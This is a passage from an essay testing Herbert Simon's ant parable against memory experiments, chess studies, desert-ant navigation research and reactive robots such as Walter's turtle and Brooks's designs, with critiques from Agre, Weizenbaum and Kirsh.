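Real subjects need many more cards than this. They typically have four seconds to respond to each card, with no paper and no instruction in the method. Simon attributes the difference to two limits on memory, which he takes from other experiments. Short-term memory holds only about seven items, and moving an item into long-term memory takes perhaps five to ten seconds. Four seconds is therefore too short for a subject to update the list of surviving concepts and store it.

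The explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it. The subjects might fail simply because nobody has taught them the method. Simon recognises this, and predicts that people who had learned the method could use it without paper if they had twenty or thirty seconds per card, but would still fail at four seconds. Experiments testing these two predictions would show whether people fail because they don't know the method or because they lack the memory to use it, but Simon says he has not run the first and does not know of anyone who has run the second.

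### Eight seconds and seven chunks

Simon's estimate of how long it takes to store something in memory comes from experiments on rote learning. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published his book on memory in 1885, learned lists of nonsense syllables with himself as the only subject. Simon calculates from these records that Ebbinghaus needed about ten to twelve seconds per syllable. College students in experiments in the 1930s, who saw the syllables one by one on a rotating drum, needed ten to fifteen. When the drum showed each syllable for two seconds instead of four, the students needed twice as many trials, so the total time hardly changed. Simon complains that psychologists mostly reported trials rather than times, and so missed how constant the learning time was.

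Learning time depends on the material. People learn unrelated one-syllable words in about a third of the time they need for the least meaningful nonsense syllables, and they learn a word of continuous prose in about a third of the time they need for an unrelated word. Simon explains these differences by counting "chunks", the largest familiar pieces of the material. QUV consists of three chunks, one for each letter, but CAT is a single chunk. EPAM, a computer program that simulates rote learning, is based on the assumption that every chunk takes the same time to store. Simon puts this time at about eight seconds, or slightly more.

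This fits the three-to-one ratio between QUV and CAT, but the absolute figures fit less well. At eight seconds per chunk, a syllable like QUV should take 24 seconds, whereas the experiments he cites give ten to fifteen. Five seconds per chunk would be closer, and Simon uses that figure elsewhere in the chapter. He claims only that the time is constant to within a factor of two, and compares it to the daily temperature in most places, which stays between 263 and 333 kelvin. The discrepancy therefore doesn't refute him, but it shows how rough the constant is.

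The second limit is the capacity of short-term memory. George Miller, who co-wrote *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, had made the number seven famous in a 1956 paper. Simon reports that people can usually repeat a string of seven to ten digits or letters immediately, but keep only two if they have to do almost anything else first. When people seem to remember more than two items after an interruption, Simon argues that they either combined the items into fewer chunks or had time to store some in long-term memory. In experiments reported by N. C. Waugh and D. A. Norman in 1965, people reliably kept the first two items and sometimes some of the others. Storing one chunk every five seconds would account for most of the extra items.

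Both limits depend on counting chunks, so an experimenter needs a way to identify a chunk that doesn't rely on how well someone remembers it. R. S. McLean and Lee Gregg found one in 1967. They asked people to learn 24 letters in scrambled order, shown on cards either singly or in groups of three, four, six or eight. Everyone who saw groups learned the list in about half the time it took the others. They then timed people as they recited the list, especially backwards, and the timing revealed short runs that mostly matched the groups on the cards or parts of them. People who had seen the letters singly tended to form their own runs of three or four.

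### Remembering a chessboard

The most striking evidence in the chapter comes from chess experiments by Adriaan de Groot and others. De Groot showed players a position from a real game, with perhaps 20 to 24 pieces, for about five seconds, then asked them to reconstruct it from memory. Masters and grandmasters did so almost without error, while weak players could place hardly any pieces. But when the pieces were arranged at random, the masters' advantage nearly vanished. In the 1981 edition of *The Psychology of Thinking*, Simon wrote that masters did "no better" on random boards than weak players did on real ones. By 1996 he had changed this to "only marginally better".

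Simon infers that masters remember relations among pieces and have no special gift for visual imagery, since such a gift would work on random boards too. To show how, he writes down nine relations from his own memory of one position, for example that Black has castled on the king's side and that a bishop there defends a knight. These relations, plus the rule that all other pieces are on their starting squares, are enough to rebuild the board. Their number also roughly fits his limits on memory, by which a player could in ten seconds hold seven chunks in short-term memory and store one or two more in long-term memory.

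However, one of the nine relations covers two pawns, the knights that attack and defend them, and a queen. If any such cluster can count as one chunk, almost any performance would fit a limit of seven chunks. Simon accepts that he needs to justify treating these clusters as units. He thinks most strong players would see them that way, and he cites a 1966 Soviet study that tracked an expert's eye movements over the same position. The eye movements tend to support his list, but they show only two of the nine relations especially clearly.

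Simon claims that the size of short-term memory and the time it takes to store a chunk are "the principal, and almost only" characteristics of the person that standard experiments reveal, which leaves room for others. He also infers that memory consists of lists whose members can themselves be lists, and he mentions work by Donald Dansereau on multiplying four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers mentally. Elementary arithmetic and the storing of intermediate results explained only about half of the time people took. Much of the rest seemed to go on fetching numbers from memory and putting them back in position.

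### What became of the limits

Both numbers have survived, but in a more complicated form. By 1996 Simon doubted that the three kinds of task Miller had brought together under the number seven all depended on one limit. He also no longer regarded the capacity of short-term memory as basically a number of items. Simon, in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), cites the psychologist Alan Baddeley's finding that its contents last only about two seconds unless the person rehearses them, aloud or silently. The capacity is therefore whatever a person can rehearse in two seconds. Other experiments suggested that it takes about 300 milliseconds to retrieve a familiar chunk from long-term memory and about 80 milliseconds to pronounce each syllable. If C is the number of chunks in the longest string a person can hold and S is the number of syllables, then

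2,000 = 300C + 80S.

By this formula, a person can hold five unrelated one-syllable words but only three three-syllable words. If the material is two familiar phrases, the person can hold 17 syllables. The formula improves on "about seven" because it explains why the number varies and makes predictions that an experiment could contradict. But it needs three measured quantities where Simon had used one, and it gives slightly fewer short words than the seven he still mentioned in 1996.

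The change in storage time matters more for the hypothesis. In the 1996 edition, Simon says there is growing evidence that storing a chunk takes eight seconds only when a person has to add a new branch to what they know. Experts already have structures with empty slots, which he calls templates or retrieval structures, and can add information to them in a second or two. A chess master who recognises the Grünfeld Defence, a standard opening, knows the positions of about a dozen pieces at once. Simon keeps the eight-second constant by restricting it to new branches, but how fast a person can store something then depends partly on what they have already learned.

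Simon wrote these reports of later research himself, and he had a theory to defend. But they show that he was willing to adjust his numbers, and the changes add no elaborate new mechanisms.

Language is a harder case for Simon's view. Leading linguists held that children could never learn to speak unless they were born with basic machinery for language. If that machinery serves only language, people have a complex inner structure that Simon's few limits don't account for. He prefers to think that language relies on features of the mind that other kinds of thinking also use, such as memory organised as lists within lists. He points out that linguists and psychologists of problem solving had arrived at very similar assumptions about memory. But he also says that the two theories grew from the same ideas about computers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had developed separately.

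### The task environment

In the cryptarithmetic puzzle, the solver's physical surroundings do not matter, and the only obstacles are the contradictions that follow from a wrong digit. Newell and Simon called such a space of choices and outcomes the "task environment". In their work of the early 1960s, as Agre and Horswill describe it, the environment amounts to the series of choices it presents to someone solving a given problem.

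Agre and Horswill think this is clearly a good way to model chess or proving theorems, where the things a person manipulates are purely formal. They also see merit in describing the world through the differences that matter to a particular agent, and do so themselves. But they object that Newell and Simon carried the resulting blur between agent and world into their theory of the mind. Newell and Simon are often unclear about whether problem solving happens entirely in the head or through a person's dealings with physical things.

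In the letter puzzle, a person who supposes that T is 1 finds the same contradiction whether they write the digit down or only imagine it. But even if an ant could imagine climbing a dunelet, doing so would not show it whether the sand would give way. Agre and Horswill say that the distinction between acting and imagining is crucial wherever actions have uncertain outcomes, and a search tree worked out in advance omits this uncertainty unless somebody includes it.

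According to Agre and Horswill, early researchers in artificial intelligence made no important distinction between a fact held in memory and one recorded in the state of the world. Treating them alike is often convenient, but they place different demands on an agent. For example, a cook who can see the broken eggs in the bowl does not have to remember breaking them.

### Does memory belong to the beach?

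Simon also counts memory as part of the environment. If psychologists discovered that a chess master's skill depends on tens of thousands of intricate patterns, he could put those patterns in the environment along with the board, so no amount of learned complexity could count against the claim that people are simple.

That part of the hypothesis is a matter of definition, but another part could have turned out false. If masters had reconstructed random boards as well as real ones, neither their knowledge of chess nor a memory of seven chunks would have explained it, and Simon would have had to credit them with some further inner ability. If the time to store a chunk had varied tenfold between tasks for no apparent reason, he could not have treated it as a constant. The experiments support the claim that the unlearned part of human thinking, as far as we can tell from behaviour, consists mainly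 of a few limits. That claim is interesting and quite close to the one Simon says he wants to test. But the experiments do not show that the complexity of what people do largely reflects the world around them, unless one already counts what they know as part of that world.

Simon draws the boundary there because people learn their strategies from a particular society and could have learned others. A psychologist who finds that subjects solve a puzzle in a certain way may have discovered something about schools rather than about the human mind. Simon says such knowledge is really sociological, and warns against mistaking learned strategies for built-in properties of the biological system. This is good advice for experimenters, but it supports a distinction between what is learned and what is innate, which differs from the distinction between an agent and its environment.

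Memories differ from physical surroundings because they travel with the agent. A chess master takes remembered patterns to the next game, whereas an ant that leaves the beach leaves the pebbles behind. This difference also affects what an observer needs to know to make predictions. An observer can predict white fur in the Arctic without looking inside the animals, but once the surroundings include a lifetime of memories, the observer has to find out what the person knows, which can't be learned by examining the chessboard.

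### Agre's charge and the reply from diagrams

Agre criticises the same pages for a different reason. He charges Simon with dropping the parable's insight a page after stating it, when he turns from agents with bodies to cognition alone. The ant's path depends on its legs, its limited view and its position on the sand. Hardly any of this applies to the person solving DONALD + GERALD, and on Agre's view the restriction to thinking removes what made the ant instructive.

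In his doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) uses the term "mentalism" for the habit of thought behind such moves, which is to explain what people do by placing a copy of the world, or of an activity in the world, inside the head. One of his examples is the word "search". An actual search involves a person and a place, such as someone looking for tin-snips on a messy workbench, but in artificial intelligence the word has come to mean a process inside a computer. Simon's chapter makes the same shift within a few pages, from an ant finding its way over sand to a search in a maze of possible digits. Agre accepts that people sometimes sit and think, but he objects to treating this as the standard case, since even someone solving a problem is usually also looking around, poking at materials, drawing diagrams and asking for help.

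Agre allows Simon one reply, the work on external memory that Simon published with Jill Larkin in 1987 as "Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth 10,000 Words". External memory means things like marks on paper, which hold information so that the person doesn't have to. Simon cites the paper in the 1996 edition, where he discusses an economist's diagram of supply and demand. If sellers will supply 2p units at price p and buyers will take 12 − p, one can set the two equal and solve for a price of 4 and a quantity of 8, or draw both lines and read off the point where they cross. Simon says that the two methods yield the same knowledge by completely different computations, perhaps with vastly different amounts of labour.

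This answers part of the charge, because a diagram on paper is outside the person in the ordinary sense and changes what the person has to do. The earlier experiments show the same idea on a smaller scale, since Simon expects almost anyone to manage the best card-sorting method with instruction, paper and a minute for each card. In cases like these he can say that the surroundings shape the thinking without redefining "surroundings" to include memory. But in the same passage he says that the processing "goes on in the mind's eye", using information read from the diagram, and he pays little attention to the hand that draws and the eye that moves over the page. The paper also stays where the economist put it and changes only when someone writes on it, whereas Agre was mainly interested in activities where the world keeps changing and a person has to keep deciding what to do next.

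### Weizenbaum and the lamppost

The angriest criticism of the evidence came from outside psychology, in Weizenbaum's *Science and the Compulsive Programmer* (1975), an essay in the magazine Partisan Review. Weizenbaum charged that Simon mistakes a distortion for a complete account, and he attacked the experiments to support this charge. He knew how easily a simple program could seem human because in the 1960s he had developed ELIZA, which Berry, in *The Limits of Computation*, calls the original ancestor of all chatbots.

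As for Simon's experiments: 

Weizenbaum objects that these experiments could never have proved Simon wrong. To test whether people's inner make-up is irrelevant to their behaviour, he writes in Partisan Review, someone might study them in grief or during a profound religious experience. Simon instead studied memorising, puzzles and other tasks that suit the laboratory. Weizenbaum compares this to a drunkard looking for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. He concludes that there is "no chance whatever" that Simon or his colleagues will come to see the hypothesis as false, since they always have another explanation available.

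This is too strong as a description of the experiments. The chess result could have gone the other way, and Simon revised several of his claims over the years. Weizenbaum also quotes Simon unfairly. He includes Simon's remark that he believes the hypothesis holds even for the whole man, but leaves out the sentence before it, in which Simon limits the discussion to thinking. Simon did not claim to have tested the hypothesis on grief.

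Simon also argued that an explanation can leave something out without denying it. In his 1992 article, he holds that explanations at different levels complement one another. Gregor Mendel could explain inheritance with abstract genes long before anyone knew what genes were made of, and geneticists don't need to refer to quarks. On this view, an account of how people solve puzzles can be true and useful without being complete.

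But Simon did publish his belief about the whole person, and none of his experiments supports it. The tasks he chose also favour his conclusion. Each has a definite goal, and most have few possible moves and a right answer that the experimenter knows in advance, so what people do is as likely as possible to be explained by the structure of the task. His treatment of memory also does give him the kind of fallback explanation that Weizenbaum had in mind. In 1992 Simon conceded that psychologists often know too little to predict behaviour "in important matters that concern us". He called this a true limitation, which they share with meteorologists and all other scientists who work outside the laboratory.

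## Experiments on real ants

Biologists have since done experiments on real ants that bear on Simon's hypothesis, mostly without him in mind. Much of the evidence comes from *Cataglyphis*, a genus of desert ants. One species, *Cataglyphis fortis*, lives on the salt pans of North Africa, which are flat and have almost no landmarks. Wehner (2003), in *Desert ant navigation*, reports that such an ant weighs about 10 milligrams and its brain about 0.1 milligrams.

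Simon's ant ought to walk straight on bare ground, and a salt pan is close to that. Wehner reproduces the track of one ant on such a pan. The ant carried food home in a nearly straight line, as expected of an animal that has a sense of where home is and nothing in its way. But its path out in search of food twisted and turned, although there was hardly anything to go round. Simon could answer that the ant does not know where the food is, and that how the food is scattered is a fact about its surroundings. Even so, the turns come from the way the ant searches rather than from obstacles in its path.

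### Path integration

An ant finds its way back by combining the steps of its outward journey into a single direct course. Cornetz argued this in 1910, in reply to Piéron's 1904 suggestion that the ant retraces those steps. The process Cornetz described is now called path integration. The ant keeps a running estimate of the direction and distance from where it is to where it started, called its home vector.

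Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, list the information that goes into it. The ant gets its direction from the light of the sky, the earth's magnetic field and the wind, and its distance from its own strides and from the movement of the scene past its eyes. The estimate then works like this:

1. The ant registers which way it is heading.
2. It registers how far it has gone on that heading.
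3. It adds this movement to a running total of all its movements since it left the nest.
4. It reverses the total to get the way home.

If the ant walks distances d₁, d₂ and so on, at headings θ₁, θ₂ and so on, measured clockwise from north, then its position relative to the nest is

east = Σ dᵢ sin θᵢ, north = Σ dᵢ cos θᵢ.

The home vector is the same pair of numbers with the signs reversed. Suppose an ant makes four moves before it finds a crumb:

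| Move | Position | Home vector | Straight-line distance home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m east | 20 m east | 20 m west | 20 m |
| 50 m north | 20 m east, 50 m north | 20 m west, 50 m south | 53.9 m |
| 10 m east | 30 m east, 50 m north | 30 m west, 50 m south | 58.3 m |
| 10 m south | 30 m east, 40 m north | 30 m west, 40 m south | 50 m |

The ant has walked 90 metres, but it can get home in 50 by heading about 37 degrees west of south. It needs to remember only the latest total, not the separate moves.

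Müller and Wehner (1988), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis*, manipulated ants' outward journeys and concluded that the ants do not perform true vector summation the way a human navigator would. The ants' method produces systematic errors. For example, an ant whose outward path turns mostly to the right veers to the right of the correct course on its way home.

The compass also shows how much an ant's surroundings differ from a person's. On a salt pan that looks featureless to a person, an ant can still find its direction from the sky. Light from a clear sky is polarised, meaning that its waves vibrate mainly in one direction, and the pattern across the sky depends on where the sun is. Ants detect this pattern with specialised receptors along the upper rim of each eye. *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye* criticises Simon for ignoring what a particular organism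 can perceive, and the polarised sky is a good example of what that would miss.

### Moving the ant

The home vector records only the ant's own walking, so it should not change when somebody picks the ant up. If an experimenter picked up the ant in the example at the crumb and released it 200 metres to the east, it should still run 50 metres on the same course and then look for its nest 200 metres east of the real one. Biologists call this spot the fictive nest.

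In *Ant Navigation*, Wehner, Boyer and colleagues (2006) studied *Melophorus bagoti*, an Australian desert ant that lives among trees and tussocks of grass. They trained three groups from one colony to visit feeders 10 metres from the nest, in directions 120 degrees apart. They then released the ants in an unfamiliar area where the tussocks stood in different places. The ants' home vectors pointed to compass headings of 180, 300 and 60 degrees, and their average headings were 180, 301 and 56 degrees.

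The three groups took three different courses over the same ground, so nothing at the release site can explain the difference. This counts against the reflex theory that some constant stimulus, such as the direction of the light, pulls the ant homeward. The ant uses the sky as a compass, but the course it takes depends on where it has been.

The ants also keep track of how far they are from home. In *Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience of a familiar route*, the experimenters caught ants at the feeder, halfway home, or just outside the nest, when they had about 8, 4 or 0 metres left to run. When released on unfamiliar ground, ants with farther left to go ran farther before they began to search. But ants that already knew a route home tended to break off the run sooner than ants that did not, so the remaining distance alone does not determine how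 far an ant runs.

Voegeli and colleagues describe how an ant carried from the feeder straight to its own nest entrance does not go in, even though the smell of the nest, the small landmarks around it and other ants going in and out are all present. Instead, the ant runs past the nest in the direction that would have brought it home from the feeder. The vector returns to zero only once the ant is inside the nest, whether it walked in or an experimenter made it go in.

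Someone who saw only this ant's track would guess that its home lay somewhere beyond the nest. During the run, the ant's behaviour tends towards using up its home vector. Normally this brings it to the nest, and an experimenter has to intervene for the vector to run out somewhere else.

These experiments strongly support Simon's claim that the homeward direction comes from something in the ant. But the ant needs cues from its surroundings to build up that direction. Ronacher (2020), in *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*, reports that when experimenters hide both the sun and the polarised sky for part of a journey, the ant leaves that part out of its running total.

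### Stilts and stumps

Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, tested the idea that ants measure distance by their strides. They let ants walk 10 metres from the nest to a feeder on normal legs, then caught them and changed the length of their legs. Some ants had pig bristles glued on as stilts, and others had their legs cut down to stumps. The ants then walked home along a longer channel. If ants take the same number of strides home as they took on the way out, those on stilts should walk too far and those on stumps should stop too soon.

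Sohn reports in *Ants on Stilts* that ants with normal legs started looking for the nest after about 10 metres, ants on stilts after 15, and ants on stumps after only 6. After a few days on their new legs, the ants with altered legs judged the distance correctly again. The stride idea also predicts this, because an ant that walks both ways on stilts takes strides of the same length in each direction.

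Stride length explains the direction of the errors, but only a little under two thirds of their size. High-speed films of walking ants showed that stilts lengthened their strides enough to predict an overshoot of about 32 per cent, but the ants overshot by about 50 per cent. The shortest stumps should have produced a shortfall of about 28 per cent, but the actual shortfall was about 44 per cent.

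The experiment bears on Simon's argument because the ants stopped in different places when only their legs had changed. The ground was still flat and the nest had not moved. The size of Volken's imaginary ant matters only when there are obstacles to step over, but the stilts made a difference even without any.

### Hills and barriers

Simon does not mention that his uneven beach would make it harder for an ant to judge its distance from the nest. An ant that climbs over a dunelet walks farther than the horizontal distance it covers. If it added up its strides without correcting for slope, every dunelet on the way out would make the nest seem farther away than it is.

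In *Distance estimation in the third dimension in desert ants*, Wohlgemuth, Ronacher and Wehner (2002) trained ants to forage over a series of hills and concluded that the ants must measure the slopes and correct for them when estimating distance. On a steady slope, the horizontal distance is the distance walked multiplied by the cosine of the slope angle, so walking 10 metres at 53 degrees covers about 6 metres horizontally. In a later experiment that Ronacher reviews, ants walked 10 metres over hills to reach a feeder at a horizontal distance of 6 metres. Back on flat ground, they searched for the nest at 5 metres or less, well short of the 10 metres they had walked.

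Nobody had worked out how they do it by the time of Ronacher's review. Experimenters had shaved the sensory hairs at the ants' joints, immobilised some of the joints, and loaded ants with almost twice their own weight, and the ants still judged the distance. However, they don't seem to keep track of height. In one test, experimenters released ants 1.5 metres above a level channel that ended in a ramp. An ant that kept track of height should have climbed 1.5 metres up the ramp to make up for the descent, but these ants climbed no higher than ants that had started on the level.

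The dunelets do shape the ant's walk, as Simon said, but the ant corrects for them when estimating where home is. Keeping track of home accurately on uneven ground takes much more than a rule for climbing slopes at an angle.

The experiment closest to Simon's parable used barriers. Wehner shows nine successive journeys of one ant between its nest and a feeder, across barriers that it could pass on the way out but not on the way back. The ant walked straight to the feeder. On the way home, the barriers repeatedly forced it aside, and each time it set a new course for the nest.

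Path integration explains the new courses. Suppose the ant in the worked example has run 10 metres towards home and has 24 metres west and 32 metres south to go. A barrier then forces it 8 metres due east. It now has 32 metres west and 32 metres south to go, so its new course is exactly south-west. The barrier causes the bend, and the updated vector determines the direction of the next leg. This is good evidence for the intermediate view, since the ant and its home were the same on both journeys and the ant met the barriers only on the way home.

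### Landmarks and learned routes

Real ants also learn to use the ground, which in the parable only gets in the ant's way. Experiments on this often start with an ant that has walked almost all the way home, so that its home vector is close to zero and gives it little help.

In *Landmarks or panoramas*, the experimenters caught ants of this kind in front of a landmark near the nest and put them back at the feeder. When the landmark was in its usual place, the ants readily ran home again. When the experimenters removed it, none of 23 ants found the nest. When they shifted it by 32 degrees, none of 31 found the nest or went to the corresponding spot in front of the landmark. In a distant area with an unfamiliar panorama, ants released near the same landmark began searching where they stood, so it did not work as a simple beacon either. The ants seem to have depended on the whole scene.

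Wehner and colleagues studied longer routes, using barriers that forced *Melophorus* ants to go out to a feeder one way and come home another. After at least three round trips, they caught ants that were about to enter the nest and released them on their own outward route. The ants searched about, and they came across their outward route 41 times but walked straight over it in 37 of those cases. A person who had walked that route as often might simply have turned round and followed it back. The ants came across their homeward route only 11 times, but in 7 of those cases they joined it at once and followed it to the nest.

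Whether the same ground guided an ant therefore depended on whether the ant had learned it on the way home or on the way out. No one could have predicted this from a perfect map of the tussocks without also knowing the ant's history. Simon could again count these memories as part of the environment, but the ant carries them with it.

When the vector and the landmarks conflict, an ant may follow either. Researchers trained ants to go home along a row of black cylinders, then tested them with the row pointing a different way from the vector. According to Wehner, about half the ants followed the vector. The others followed the cylinders but kept updating their vectors, and when they left the row they headed directly for the nest's position according to the vector. *The Guidance of Desert Ants by Extended Landmarks* reports that when experimenters rotated a barrier, ants taken from the feeder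 steered between their usual compass direction and the direction the barrier now indicated. Ants tested after they had almost reached home relied mainly on what they saw.

These experiments support Simon's claim that the surroundings shape the ant's track. They also show that the surroundings can steer an ant as well as obstruct it, and that how they do so depends on the ant's memory and on how much of its vector is left.

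### A shortcut without a map

Tolman's rat had a map, and psychologists have often taken a new shortcut between two familiar places as proof that an animal has one. Voegeli and colleagues showed that ants can take such a shortcut without seeing a single landmark. In fieldwork from 2005, which they published in full in December 2024, they trained ants to visit feeder A, 4.5 metres from the nest, and feeder B, 5.7 metres away at an angle of 45 degrees to the first. The ants walked in channels that hid everything but a strip of sky. By the law of cosines, the two feeders were

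√(4.5² + 5.7² − 2 × 4.5 × 5.7 × cos 45°) ≈ 4.1 metres

apart. In the test, an ant arrived at A, found no food, and could enter a new channel that ran to both sides of A. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first turn on the side where B would have been. Of 17 ants that knew only feeder A, 8 turned back first on the left and 9 on the right.

A third of the trained ants still turned first on the wrong side, but where the ants searched is better evidence. Seeing only a strip of sky distorts an ant's compass by an amount that depends on the time of day. The researchers used measurements of this distortion to calculate where the ants should wrongly believe B to be. The ants searched most at places nearer to these predicted positions than to B's true position. Their errors revealed their inner workings, as Simon would expect.

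Voegeli and her colleagues think that an ant stores a vector for each feeding place and can recall it days later. When it doesn't find enough food at A, the ant recalls the vector for B and walks until its running total of distance and direction matches that vector. Collett, Collett and Wehner (1999), in *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants*, had described the same kind of comparison for ants returning to one feeder. A vector that an ant recalls before setting out represents a course of action, so these ants have a very modest plan, consisting of a direction and a distance.

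The shortcut fits well with the view in *No Need for a Cognitive Map* (Cruse and Wehner, 2011), but it does not settle whether all insects navigate without such a map. Some researchers hold that honeybees use something like a map, and others dispute their evidence.

### The insect brain and the latest fieldwork

Much of the neural work on path integration concerns the central complex, a region in the middle of the insect brain. In the leading type of model, nearby neurons excite one another and inhibit those farther off, which keeps the activity in a single "bump". *Can the insect path integration memory be a bump attractor* (preLights) explains that the bump stays where it is until a signal from outside the network moves it, so its position can store a value. If the neurons form a ring, the bump's position can represent a compass direction.

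In 1995, researchers independently proposed ring models for rats and for desert ants. Since then, they have studied such circuits most closely in fruit flies, and also in bees. Voegeli and colleagues point out that these circuits could perform different computations, and that behavioural experiments are still needed to find out which ones an ant or a bee uses. Applying the fly results to *Cataglyphis* is reasonable but remains partly an inference from one insect to another.

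*A Vector-Based Computational Model of Multimodal Insect Learning Walks* (2025) simulates the short trips round the nest on which ants learn what it looks like. The simulation does not model the neurons involved in path integration. It adds up movements directly, with a small random error at each step, and uses the resulting home vector as one input to the learning. Voegeli and her colleagues likewise think that ants need path integration to learn landmarks at all. If so, the two abilities are less separate than the tests with moved landmarks suggest.

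Even on a salt pan, the last few metres before the nest contain cues, including the smell of the nest and the sight of its hill. Fieldwork in Tunisia in 2024 and 2025 studied both. For *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, researchers flattened the hill round a nest and placed a feeder 12 metres away, at right angles to the wind, so that the ants' way home and the drifting smell of the nest lay in different directions. As the title indicates, the home vector's influence on whether ants follow the smell depends on the circumstances. For *How the desert ant Cataglyphis fortis uses its nest hill for homing*, researchers tested whether ants could tell nests apart by their hills. In June and July 2025, they caught ants 2.75 metres from home and released them at the same distance from either their own nest or a foreign one.

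Ants that lay scent trails create part of the surroundings that guide their nestmates. *Combining social and private information*, a review of work on these ants, argues that besides pointing the way, a trail can reassure an ant that it is on course and help it learn the route.

### How simple is the ant?

In The Conversation's *We've been looking at ant intelligence the wrong way*, an ant-navigation researcher answers Simon directly, writing that Simon would be surprised at how complex insects are. The article lists many cues that ants use, including sun position, polarised light, visual panoramas, odours, wind, slope, ground texture and step-counting, and suggests that the full list is probably longer than it is for humans. Ants also have separate routines for following a vector, following a familiar scene and searching when lost. The researcher's team found another routine. An ant moved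 to unfamiliar ground will backtrack along the compass direction it has just travelled, but only if it saw the surroundings of its nest shortly before it got lost. This makes sense because such an ant has probably gone past the nest.

This evidence counts heavily against Simon's illustration of an ant that follows a few rules for slopes and obstacles. Seth simplifies the ant further by summarising the parable as a rule for avoiding clumps of sand, without mentioning home. But most of the mechanisms biologists have found are needed for the ant's sense of home.

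But Simon could fairly reply that the test is whether quite simple properties account for the ant's behaviour, and some of the biologists' own models do rather well on it. *A simple mathematical model using centred loops and random perturbations accurately reconstructs search patterns observed in desert ants* describes one such model, and says in its introduction that a simple model can also recreate path integration, though real ants make more errors and are more flexible. Baddeley, Graham and colleagues (2012), in *A Model of Ant Route Navigation Driven by Scene Familiarity*, reproduced many features of learned routes with a model that needs no compass or distance information and no instructions about when or what to learn. Voegeli and colleagues go further and claim that two routines, path integration and the matching of views, can account for all the navigation observed so far in desert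 ants, provided the ant weights each routine by its reliability.

A description with two main routines is short partly because it takes a lot for granted, including a compass that works from a strip of sky, a measure of distance that corrects for hills, a store of remembered scenes and some way of judging how reliable each source is. Simon never said how many such parts a simple system may have, so the experiments can't refute him. They do support the modest claim that a desert ant needs fewer abilities than an observer might suppose, since it appears to need neither a map nor a record of height. They give less support to the stronger claim that the complexity of its behaviour largely reflects the ground, because the ants that ran past their own nest, the ants on stilts and the ants that ignored their outward route all behaved in ways that the ground alone would not explain.

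Applying these results to people would be a mistake. Humans can integrate their paths to some extent, but that ability has little to do with how they solve arithmetic puzzles or decide what to do after lunch. The experimenters also knew a laden ant's goal before they began, whereas a person's goal is often in doubt. Nor do the results show what a machine needs in order to get home, because a robot with a satellite receiver can do it without counting steps.

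## Robots and programs built on the same idea

Nobody knows everything that is inside an ant, but the builder of a machine knows what went into it. If a simple machine does something complicated, its builder can be sure that the behaviour doesn't require a complicated machine. Simon only imagined his ant-sized automaton, but Grey Walter's turtle, which he mentions alongside it, was real. Researchers have since built other robots and programs to find out how little an agent needs.

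### Walter's turtle and a LEGO copy

Walter built his first turtles in the late 1940s. Each had a light sensor, a contact that closed when something pushed against the shell, one motor for driving and another for steering. In the dark, the steering motor kept turning and the turtle wandered in loops. A moderate light stopped the steering, so the turtle drove towards it, but a very bright light made it turn away. When it hit an obstacle, it pushed and turned until it was clear. As its battery ran down, it became less sensitive to light, so the bright lamp in its nest no longer repelled it and it drove in to recharge.

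The turtle also carried a small lamp that went out whenever the sensor found a light to steer by. In front of a mirror, the turtle headed for the reflection of its own lamp, and the lamp went out. With the reflection gone, the turtle began searching again and the lamp came back on. This cycle made the turtle flicker and jig, although Walter had given it no rule about mirrors.

Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson (2010), in *From Bricks to Brains*, discuss this "mirror dance" and explain how to build a similar turtle out of LEGO. Their program has layers for driving, steering, responding to light and avoiding obstacles. They watch the robot with only the driving layer, then add the others one at a time to see what each contributes. They test one of Braitenberg's two-sensor vehicles by changing its surroundings instead, from a simple world to a more complex one. This is close to the comparison Simon's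 parable calls for, of the same agent on smooth and rough ground.

### Brooks's robots and Kirsh's objection

The layered design comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who called it the subsumption architecture. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, explains and then criticises the thinking behind it. Brooks divides behaviour into activities such as wandering or avoiding obstacles. Each activity has its own sensing and control, and they all run in parallel. The builder gets the simplest activities working reliably before adding others on top. The parts are small devices with a few internal states, and each reads perhaps only 10 or 20 bits of information. None of them maintains a model of the world, because the robot can find out what it needs by looking again.

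Kirsh illustrates this with an insect that feeds on sugar and lives among slow predators. It has modules for feeding, moving, running away and stopping short. When something looms in front of it, the stopping module sends a signal that overrides the others. The insect sometimes feeds and sometimes flees, as if it were choosing between goals, but no part of it compares them. Its designer set the priorities in the wiring, and the surroundings determine which module is active at any moment. Similarly, in a robot that collects drink cans, the module that moves the hand might take over as soon as the view stops moving and a streak of red appears.

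Kirsh argues that behaviour controlled by the situation can be much more complex than the chain of stimulus and response in the reflex theory, although the two ideas may sound alike. His example is a jigsaw puzzle. The shapes of the pieces may determine where each one goes, but nobody could list in advance the stimuli that cause each placement, because what a person sees depends on where they look, and where they look depends on what they have just done.

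According to Kirsh, Brooks thinks about 97 per cent of human activity works without concepts, through kinds of control we share with insects. There is no agreed way to count human activities, so the figure is best read as "nearly all". Kirsh accepts that the situation largely controls walking, juggling and tying shoelaces. But he is not convinced that robots which wander, avoid obstacles and follow corridors are a first step towards everything else.

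Kirsh uses "concept" to mean the ability to recognise what several things have in common and to combine it freely with other ideas. Someone with the concept of red can understand that both apples and paint can be red, and can consider whether something out of sight might be red too. Concepts also let people judge that the person in front of them is the one they met yesterday. Kirsh holds that some kinds of perception, learning and control require concepts, and that concepts make other kinds computationally simpler.

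Kirsh also says that much thinking, such as taking advice, remembering a similar case or preparing for something, needs concepts but not a detailed model of the world. Such thinking can also be fast. Someone composing a sentence chooses among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds, and Kirsh has no doubt that this involves concepts. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that quick action cannot involve concepts, but it does not show that any particular quick action, such as catching a ball, uses them.

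Part of the dispute is about what counts as a representation. Brooks says that his robots do without representations, but Kirsh points out that they are full of wires whose signals vary with the surroundings. If such signals count as representations, Brooks's robots use them too. Kirsh therefore directs his objection at the claim about concepts. A robot in a corridor is weak evidence for that claim, because moving through a corridor requires so little use of concepts.

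### Pengi

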